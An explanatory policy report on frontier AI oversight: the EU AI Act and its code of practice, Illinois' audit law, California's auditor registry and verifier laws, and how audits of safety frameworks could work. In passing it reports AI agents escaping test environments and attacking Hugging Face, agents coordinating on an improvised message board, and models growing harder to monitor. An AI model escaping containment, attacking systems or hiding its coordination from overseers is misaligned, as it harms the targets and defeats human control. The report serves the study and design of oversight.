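On 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the code meets the requirements of the Act, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Board, which represents the member states, separately found the code adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice* reports that the code remains subject to monitoring and possible changes. If the AI Office had found the code inadequate, the Commission could have issued its own common rules, which gave companies a reason to help produce an acceptable text.

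The Commission assessed only the code, which describes what a good framework should contain. It did not approve any company's framework.

### What signing changes, and who signed

A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. The European Commission's *Article 101* also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

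Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* is more cautious, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act, though it would have some difficulty explaining why if the company had followed every part of a code that the Commission itself called adequate.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under the Act and must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The company could, for example, compare its practices with the code and justify each difference. The Commission then has to judge whether those practices are adequate.

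| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Pleias, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo, LINAGORA |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Declined to sign | Meta |

As of September 2026, the Commission's list doesn't show which chapters each of the 21 signatories signed. The safety chapter is optional for companies that have no model with systemic risk and don't plan one, so some of the smaller companies may have signed only the other two chapters.

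### From the framework to the incident report

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter of the code in full. A signatory starts by writing a framework that covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will reach the next one.

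OpenAI may already fall short of this. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written partly for the European rules, has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The code lets a company use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but not for these four. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail in private. If it hasn't, the office can ask about this specific gap, whereas California can't object to it under SB 53.

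Before releasing a model, the company decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for mistakes in its tests. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. It explains its decision in a Model Report, which also contains its test results and, for each relevant test, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

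Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is at least about as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or the company searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

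The table shows what the AI Office can do at each step under the code alone.

| Step | When the AI Office hears of it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company writes or changes its framework | Within five business days of the company confirming the text | Read the full text, without redactions |
| The company decides that a model's risks are acceptable | In the Model Report | Read the reasons |
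| The company files a Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Read it, demand more samples from the tests, and refuse the extra time if it doubts the company's good faith |
| Outsiders evaluate the model | With the Model Report | Read any available reports, or the company's reasons for having no evaluator |
| A serious incident occurs | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Read the first report, then updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident |

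The AI Office cannot reject anything under the code, and it has little time to read a company's documents before a release. A company must confirm its first framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market and then has five business days to send it to the office, which may leave the office only a week to read it. The company can send the Model Report on the day of release.

When a company changes its framework, it must also keep the framework "state-of-the-art". If it raised a danger threshold, the AI Office would receive the new text and an explanation within about a week, and could then argue that the company no longer had an adequate way of controlling the risk. Once a year, or sooner if something goes wrong, the company must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. Because the company makes both assessments itself, they do not replace an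 independent audit.

A company has two days to report an incident if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The cybersecurity category would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face much more clearly than SB 53 does.

The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. An Australian rule with the same five-day limit would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it did.

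### What the Commission can do under the Act

The AI Act gives the Commission powers that the code lacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and model recalls among the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission must wait until August 2027 to use its full powers on models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

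The Commission can ask a company for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the model's source code and weights, and as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing.

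The Commission chooses these experts and checks whether they have had contracts with the company or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, each company chooses its own auditor.

If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that evaluations can take place before release. The company may also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding. As with Facebook's settlement with the FTC, the company then can't drop its commitments just by publishing a new policy.

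The Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must have initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The Commission can therefore stop a company from acting on a bad safety decision. But the Act doesn't expressly let it rewrite a company's framework, and a company doesn't need its approval before releasing a model, so a release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes.

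### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

The Commission has to set a proportionate fine, so the actual amount could be far below the maximum. A fine of 0.5% of turnover would cost the larger developer €100 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

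To fine a company, the Commission has to show that the company broke the Act, refused to provide information or access to a model, gave misleading answers, or ignored a measure that the Commission had required. Breaking the code isn't enough. A company's failure to follow its own framework is good evidence that it didn't control its risks, but the company can argue that it controlled them in some other way. California's law is stricter on this point, because the failure is itself a violation there. The European system is better suited to punishing a company whose framework was too weak.

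### The first requests, and the dispute over internal tests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

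Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. But Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", a phrase European regulators often use for requests that a company may decline to answer. The title probably makes little difference here, because Mondaq describes the right not to answer only for AI systems, such as finished products, while Article 101 lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model for not complying with a request.

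By October, the AI Office was inquiring into OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November, the office sent both companies further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

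Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This seriously weakens any duty to report, because a five-day deadline doesn't start until the company notices the incident.

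Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

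The Act exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market, and any case would have to deal with that exemption. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins at all, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI could argue that its agents attacked Hugging Face during the kind of internal test that the Act exempts.

The Commission has a good answer to that, because Article 55 expressly requires companies to assess and reduce risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if it began only at release. By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted that they should manage risks during development, although a voluntary code can't extend the law.

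OpenAI may have a better argument about timing. The attack came in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, but the duties in Article 55 had applied since August 2025. A court might have to decide whether the Commission can punish a breach that happened before it had the power to fine. The timing argument would not protect either company from a fine for inadequate safeguards that remained in place after 2 August.

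### Challenging a decision in court

Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The company can see the documents that the Commission relies on, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years.

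The company can then challenge the Commission's fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it, so a company with a weak case risks paying more. A company can also ask the courts to annul other binding decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model. Suing doesn't automatically suspend the order, so the company would normally have to obey it unless a judge agreed to a pause.

Courts can review a company's complaint only once the Commission has made a decision. If the AI Office reads a company's framework and only tells it that the framework seems weak, there is usually nothing to challenge. Officials can therefore press for changes informally, but the company can ignore them until they use a formal power.

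### Extending the code to companies that never signed

Under Article 56 of the Act, the Commission can approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU (quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*). The Commission would do this through an implementing act, a type of regulation it adopts after a committee of member states' representatives votes on the draft. This wouldn't require a new law from the European Parliament.

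There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power. In September 2026 it still described the code as voluntary.

It's also unclear what general validity would mean for Meta. It might only let all providers, including those that hadn't signed, rely on the code, or it might oblige them all to follow it. Meta would have a strong argument against the second reading, because the Act lets companies that don't follow a code demonstrate compliance in other ways. An approved code could also go out of date. The experts who drafted the safety chapter recommended regular updates, for example every two years, and the Commission might need a new implementing act for each update.

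### Whether the code is too vague or too burdensome

Much of the safety chapter relies on broad terms. Safeguards must be "appropriate" and risks "acceptable", and each company defines its own risk tiers. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and their supporters object that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check them. Broad terms are also a problem in court, because a company can plausibly say it didn't know its safeguards fell short.

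The Commission can partly solve this by making specific demands before it punishes anyone. It could test a model, find that its monitoring fails, and require the company to fix that fault by a certain date. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it for ignoring a clear demand, and wouldn't have to persuade a judge of what "appropriate" means. Other parts of the code, like the deadlines for reports, are already precise.

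This approach requires experts who can find the fault. In July 2025 the chapter's drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to pay technical specialists far more than usual to compete for them. A panel of 60 independent scientists now supports the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel should help with difficult questions, but somebody still has to read every Model Report and follow up on it.

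Companies have mostly complained about the burden. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that xAI signed the safety chapter but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Google signed the whole code but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

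These complaints are weak objections to the safety chapter. xAI criticised the other chapters but accepted this one. Large developers also produce much of the required material anyway. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Model Reports as basically the system cards that companies already write. The code also lets companies reuse earlier assessments that still apply and allows smaller companies to file less detailed reports.

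The burden could grow as computing gets cheaper. The drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them far less capable than the leading models. The drafters asked the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for companies to show that a model doesn't belong in the regulated group. Otherwise, the AI Office would have to spend much of its time reading reports on models that pose little danger.

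## Illinois and California: the first laws on auditing frontier developers

Under the European code of practice, each developer assesses for itself whether it has followed its safety framework. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check this. The state's governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent duty.

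In September 2026 California enacted two laws about the auditors themselves. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

### What Illinois requires, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely tracks SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers the same large developers and lets each one write its own framework, but adds an audit requirement.

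The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework, follow it or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or after.

The ban on false statements applies from 2027, without that delay. Developers may not materially mislead people about catastrophic risk or, if they are large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. As in California, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban probably covers what a company says in 2027 about the framework it wrote for California, because the Act's definition of a framework isn't limited to documents written for Illinois.

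The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify with the help of AI specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an auditor could also earn consulting fees from the developer.

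The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and restrict copying and note-taking. But an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputed. The Act also doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or test a model.

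The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry them out;
- the audit's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

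The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either office asks for access to the report, the Act still allows redactions. The attorney general might obtain the full text with a subpoena during an investigation. This possibility seems to be why the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests.

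A developer that fails to get an audit, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited statement can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

### What "substantial compliance" would mean

The Act doesn't define substantial compliance. Suppose a developer promised to run 20 tests before each release and skipped one. If the skipped test largely repeated another, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer had substantially complied. If it was the only test of whether the model could evade its monitors, the auditor should probably report a material deviation, even though the developer ran the other 19.

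The developer could owe a penalty in either case, because the penalty section applies to any failure to follow a framework. The severity of the failure affects only the amount. A favourable audit therefore doesn't protect a company from a lawsuit, though it would help the company argue that it honestly believed its claims of compliance.

The audit covers the Act's section on frameworks, but the duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section. So an auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident on time, unless the developer promised timely reporting in its framework.

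### What Illinois leaves open

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act doesn't name anyone to write or choose them. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades. For frontier AI, two competent auditors could use very different methods and both claim to have followed best practice.

The Act doesn't assign anyone to check the auditors. The emergency management agency could probably afford to do it, since large developers must pay the costs of administering the Act. But the only fines it can impose itself concern the statements that developers must file from 2027 to disclose their owners and contacts. The Act's main penalties apply only to developers, so the main risks for a careless auditor would be damage to its reputation or a lawsuit under another law.

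The developer must publish an adverse finding, subject to redactions, but the Act doesn't require it to fix the problem or delay a release. The attorney general can sue over the breach that the auditor found. The finding also makes it risky for the developer to keep telling the public that it follows its framework, because it would struggle to show good faith.

The Act neither requires nor forbids the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate, so a developer that follows a weak framework can still get a good report. The auditor has more room for criticism when reviewing internal controls, and might find, for example, that the executive responsible for safety has no authority to delay a release.

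An auditor may have to judge adequacy anyway if a framework uses a test as broad as the "strong argument" in Anthropic's policy.

Developers may eventually be able to satisfy the Illinois Act by complying with a federal rule instead. The state's emergency management agency may accept a federal rule only if it requires incident reports and independent audits that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter. A company that chose this option and broke the federal rule would also violate the Illinois Act. The White House Accord probably wouldn't qualify, since its four layers include an outside auditor but no incident reporting.

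### California's registry of auditors

Under the first of California's two laws, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit checks the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so checking compliance with SB 53 would count. The law applies to auditors of all kinds of AI, not just frontier models.

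An auditor registers by giving the agency a description of its services, any certifications it holds and the procedure it follows. The agency publishes this information without testing the auditor's competence and includes a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. The agency can add professional standards later, which may matter more than the registry.

California's rules on auditors' conduct are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor can't evaluate a system it helped to design, or use anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. It must disclose important gaps in its evidence and access, and keep its documentation for ten years. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence instead.

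Legislators weakened one rule before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so they could accept an offer the day after finishing. That gives auditors who hope for an offer a reason to be lenient.

Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. The agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, although it must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest its removal. Complaints about accountants go to the state's accountancy board.

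This system depends on someone noticing a bad audit. The auditor gives its report to the developer, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. A developer that received an undeservedly good report is unlikely to complain. The auditor's employees are better placed to complain, and the law protects them from retaliation.

Registration fees will pay for the system. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If the enacted version cost as much and 100 auditors registered, the average fee could be $50,000 to $100,000, which would be hard for a small research nonprofit to pay.

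### California's voluntary verifiers

The second law creates an official status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) calls them independent verification organisations. Companies, universities and nonprofits can apply. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing them and develop procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal will include conflicts of interest, misleading applications and poor cybersecurity.

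Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency decides whether to designate them. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards for AI audits. The enacted version tells the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

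The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator McNerney's office, the bill's author. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and those that do gain little. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court would probably have considered such an audit anyway.

The original proposal would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage, so a victim could have lost even with good evidence that the developer was careless. Under a later version, courts would only have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim could have proved otherwise. Legislators eventually dropped both provisions.

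| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who can do the work? | A competent third party that the developer chooses | Any registered auditor, from 2029 | Organisations that the state designates |
| Who oversees the auditor? | Nobody in particular | The Government Operations Agency, or the accountancy board | The Government Operations Agency |
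| What does the developer gain? | It avoids a penalty | Nothing specific | Evidence that a court may consider |

Illinois requires audits but doesn't supervise the auditors. California supervises auditors but doesn't require audits, and its registry seems to cover only audits of compliance with California's own laws, so developers can't count on it to make up for the missing supervision in Illinois.

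### The proposals behind licensed verifiers

California's original bill resembled the plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Under this plan, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose a body, meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, people harmed when someone misused the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages.

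Ball argues that without this trade, judges and juries with no expertise in AI will write the first real safety standards as they rule on individual accidents. He compares AI to the telephone network, where fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because a criminal used its lines. He also argues that competing private bodies could try different methods, including automated monitoring, faster than a single regulator.

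The protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also wouldn't affect consumer protection law, so Bonta could still have brought his deception claim against OpenAI. Harm from a developer's own use of its models wouldn't be covered either. One of Ball's examples is a model that escapes from a secure environment inside the company, which is close to what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

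Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would require companies to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve those results. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system might regulate. They first released the idea in 2019.

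Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market to solve two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and industry bodies that have the skill lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. In a regulatory market, elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and private regulators would work out the technical methods. Hadfield and Clark concede that this won't work everywhere.

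A federal law based on the compulsory version would face the same constitutional objections as the horse-racing Act, because private regulators could penalise companies that were forced to join. Under Ball's proposal, developers could avoid the private bodies by giving up the legal protection.

### Would developers choose the most lenient verifier?

The main objection to all these arrangements is that developers will pick the least demanding verifier, and verifiers will then compete for their business by demanding less. This is a serious concern given the record of the expert panels that food manufacturers chose to judge their own ingredients.

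Ball's safeguard against lenient verifiers is to let the commission revoke a private verifier's licence if it finds that the verifier ignored violations. Every developer that the verifier certified then loses its protection from lawsuits, which would give careful companies a reason to avoid a verifier known for careless clients.

This could work with many developers and several verifiers, but only a few companies build frontier models, and most of them might choose the same verifier. Revoking that verifier's licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might hesitate to revoke it, and developers might expect that hesitation. The threat of revocation would also be much weaker if developers lost protection only for future harm.

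The commission also has to find out when a private body is being lenient. Ball proposes regular audits of these bodies and would let the commission investigate them, which would help. But he opposes giving the commission broad power to make rules, so it couldn't easily set a minimum standard for all of them.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would audit each private regulator against outcomes the government had set, and a regulator whose clients caused too much harm could lose its licence. This is a good safeguard where harm happens often enough to measure, as with bank fraud or car accidents.

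This evidence is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% a year under a strict regulator and 5% under a lenient one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 98% and 77%, respectively. Five years without one would therefore be weak evidence that a regulator was strict, even though the lenient regulator allowed ten times the risk.

A government could instead count smaller failures, such as agents escaping from their test environments. Ball similarly suggests that lawmakers set targets for incidents once they have better data. But a lenient regulator may find fewer of its clients' failures and so look better than a strict one. The government would need another source of information, such as its own tests or reports from victims.

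The enacted laws have weaker safeguards than either proposal. In Illinois, a developer can't pay its auditor more for a good result, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. The auditor also has no licence that could be revoked. The published report should help, because journalists and rival auditors can compare its methods with those in other reports, provided the developer doesn't redact too much.

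Under SB 813, California can remove a bad verifier, but the verifier's clients would lose very little. When legislators dropped the protection from lawsuits, they gave up the threat that Ball's safeguard depends on. They also made a lenient verifier less valuable, because its approval no longer shields a careless developer from lawsuits by the people it harms. That was probably a good choice, because nobody knows yet how well the state will supervise verifiers.

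A government could avoid the problem by assigning auditors itself, much as the European Commission appoints its own experts to evaluate models. Developers could still pay for the audits through a fee. But assigning auditors would reduce the competition over price and methods that Ball, Hadfield and Clark hope for, and it would require an agency with enough expertise to choose well.

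## What an audit of an AI safety framework would need

Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but nobody has yet written such standards for AI safety frameworks. Two papers propose how an audit could work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) deals with whether a company follows its own framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors also judge the company against outside standards. METR, whose staff helped write both papers, evaluates AI models and could expect more work if companies adopted these proposals.

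### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against standards that include regulations, industry best practices and the company's own policies. Such an audit therefore combines a compliance audit with an adequacy review.

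An auditor who tests one model for three weeks can be much less certain than one who works inside the company for years. The proposal therefore has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | The company's statements are largely true |
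| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; staff from several departments | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of all models; continuous monitoring; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
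| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and can discover carelessness or cherry-picked results. An AAL-3 audit should expose most deliberate concealment. An AAL-4 audit should expose even fairly small hidden training runs, a capability that might matter if the United States and China ever had to verify each other's promises.

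In January 2026 the researchers considered AAL-1 achievable and noted that there had been early pilots. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but these dates were very uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

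They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest of the company. In June 2026, an auditor might have found ChatGPT's safeguards working properly while agents in OpenAI's internal tests were using a message board they had improvised.

### Reviewers, evidence and results

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer: the Big Four accounting firms, organisations that evaluate AI models, consultancies, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms. The accountants know how to check compliance and keep secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators like METR have the opposite strengths. The researchers therefore suggest that an accounting firm could lead the review and hire an evaluator for the technical work.

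Auditors can sort evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes written processes and internal reports. Operational evidence, from interviews, messages and watching people work, shows what staff actually do. Technical evidence comes from the models, their logs and the auditors' own tests.

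A reviewer can report the result by grading each commitment directly, for example as "compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant". Alternatively, someone can first translate the commitments into specific controls, and the reviewer then checks a sample of those controls. A reviewer could also score how mature the company's processes are, but the researchers think this probably goes beyond a compliance review.

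They combine these options into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus interviews | All four tiers |
| Assessment | Grade the framework as written | Check a few controls | Check a detailed set of controls |
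| What the public sees | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What customers and government see | Nothing more | A summary report | Detailed results |
| If the company falls short | It delays nothing | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

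The researchers think leading developers could manage either of the first two packages in their first review. The minimalist package might help a company's board but would give outsiders almost no reason to trust the company. An audit firm could review the organisation chart and find serious problems, and the public would learn only that the firm had visited.

### A worked example: one safeguard and one test

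Suppose a developer's framework bars it from deploying a model in its top risk tier for cyberattacks, even internally, until the model's misuse filter blocks at least 99% of a fixed set of 1,000 harmful requests. On 8 April the developer releases such a model and reports that the filter blocked 99.3% of the requests.

An auditor can use public documents to confirm that the company claims to have passed and that the reported figure is high enough. A reported figure of 98%, or no figure, would already be a problem. But these documents can't show that anyone ran the test, or that the company tested the filter it now uses.

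The auditor learns much more **from internal records and interviews**. A log shows that the filter blocked 993 of the 1,000 requests on 2 April, and the executive who approved the release cited that result. This supports the company's claim about the public release. Other records show that employees had been using the model since 20 March, so the company broke its rule on internal deployment. An engineer mentions that her team had adjusted the filter using the same 1,000 requests, so it may be worse at blocking new ones.

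The auditor can check this by rerunning the test. On the version customers use, the filter blocks 991 of the original requests, which is consistent with the log. The auditor then writes 1,000 new requests of the same kind, and the filter misses 42. A filter that blocked 99% of such requests would miss about 10 and would almost never miss 42 by chance.

The auditor should report that the company broke its rule for internal use but complied with it for the public release, since the framework specified the original requests. The report should also disclose the 42 misses, because they show that the safeguard is weaker than the published figure suggests.

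None of this shows that 99% is high enough. If each harmful request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. An adequacy review would assess whether the company should accept that risk.

### How "adequate safeguards" defeats the audit

If the framework required only "adequate safeguards" before deployment, the auditor would find the same facts but could not establish a breach. The company could say that lighter safeguards were adequate in March because only employees had access, and that a filter that misses 42 requests in 1,000 is adequate. It could say the same of a filter that missed 200.

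The auditor can check whether somebody decided that the safeguards were adequate, and whether that person recorded any reasons. To assess whether the decision was right, the auditor has to choose whose judgement counts. Almost any safeguard passes if the company's judgement counts, but if the auditor's does, the company can reply that it never promised to meet the auditor's standard.

Turning the vague promise into controls could solve this, but only if the company sets the controls before it sees the test results. Otherwise it can choose a threshold that its model has already met. The controls should also be public, so that readers of the audit know what the auditor tested.

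Homewood and colleagues suggest rewriting vague promises in the framework itself. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially". Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company instead specify which sources it will consult about new measures, how it will choose among those measures and who will put them in place.

Auditing even a precise promise requires a standard for judging the evidence, such as how hard an auditor should try to get around the filter. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. An early standard called AEF-1 includes rules on auditors' pay, conflicts of interest and freedom to choose their methods. These rules can make an auditor more trustworthy, but they don't specify how well a filter has to work.

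Reports should also state exactly what a test was meant to prove, as OpenAI recommends in its guidance on outside evaluations. "The filter blocks 99% of these 1,000 requests" is a much narrower claim than "criminals can't use this model for cyberattacks".

### Access without leaks

The auditor in the example needed a test log, a deployment record, a candid engineer and the working filter. The company could have hidden a problem by withholding any of them. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

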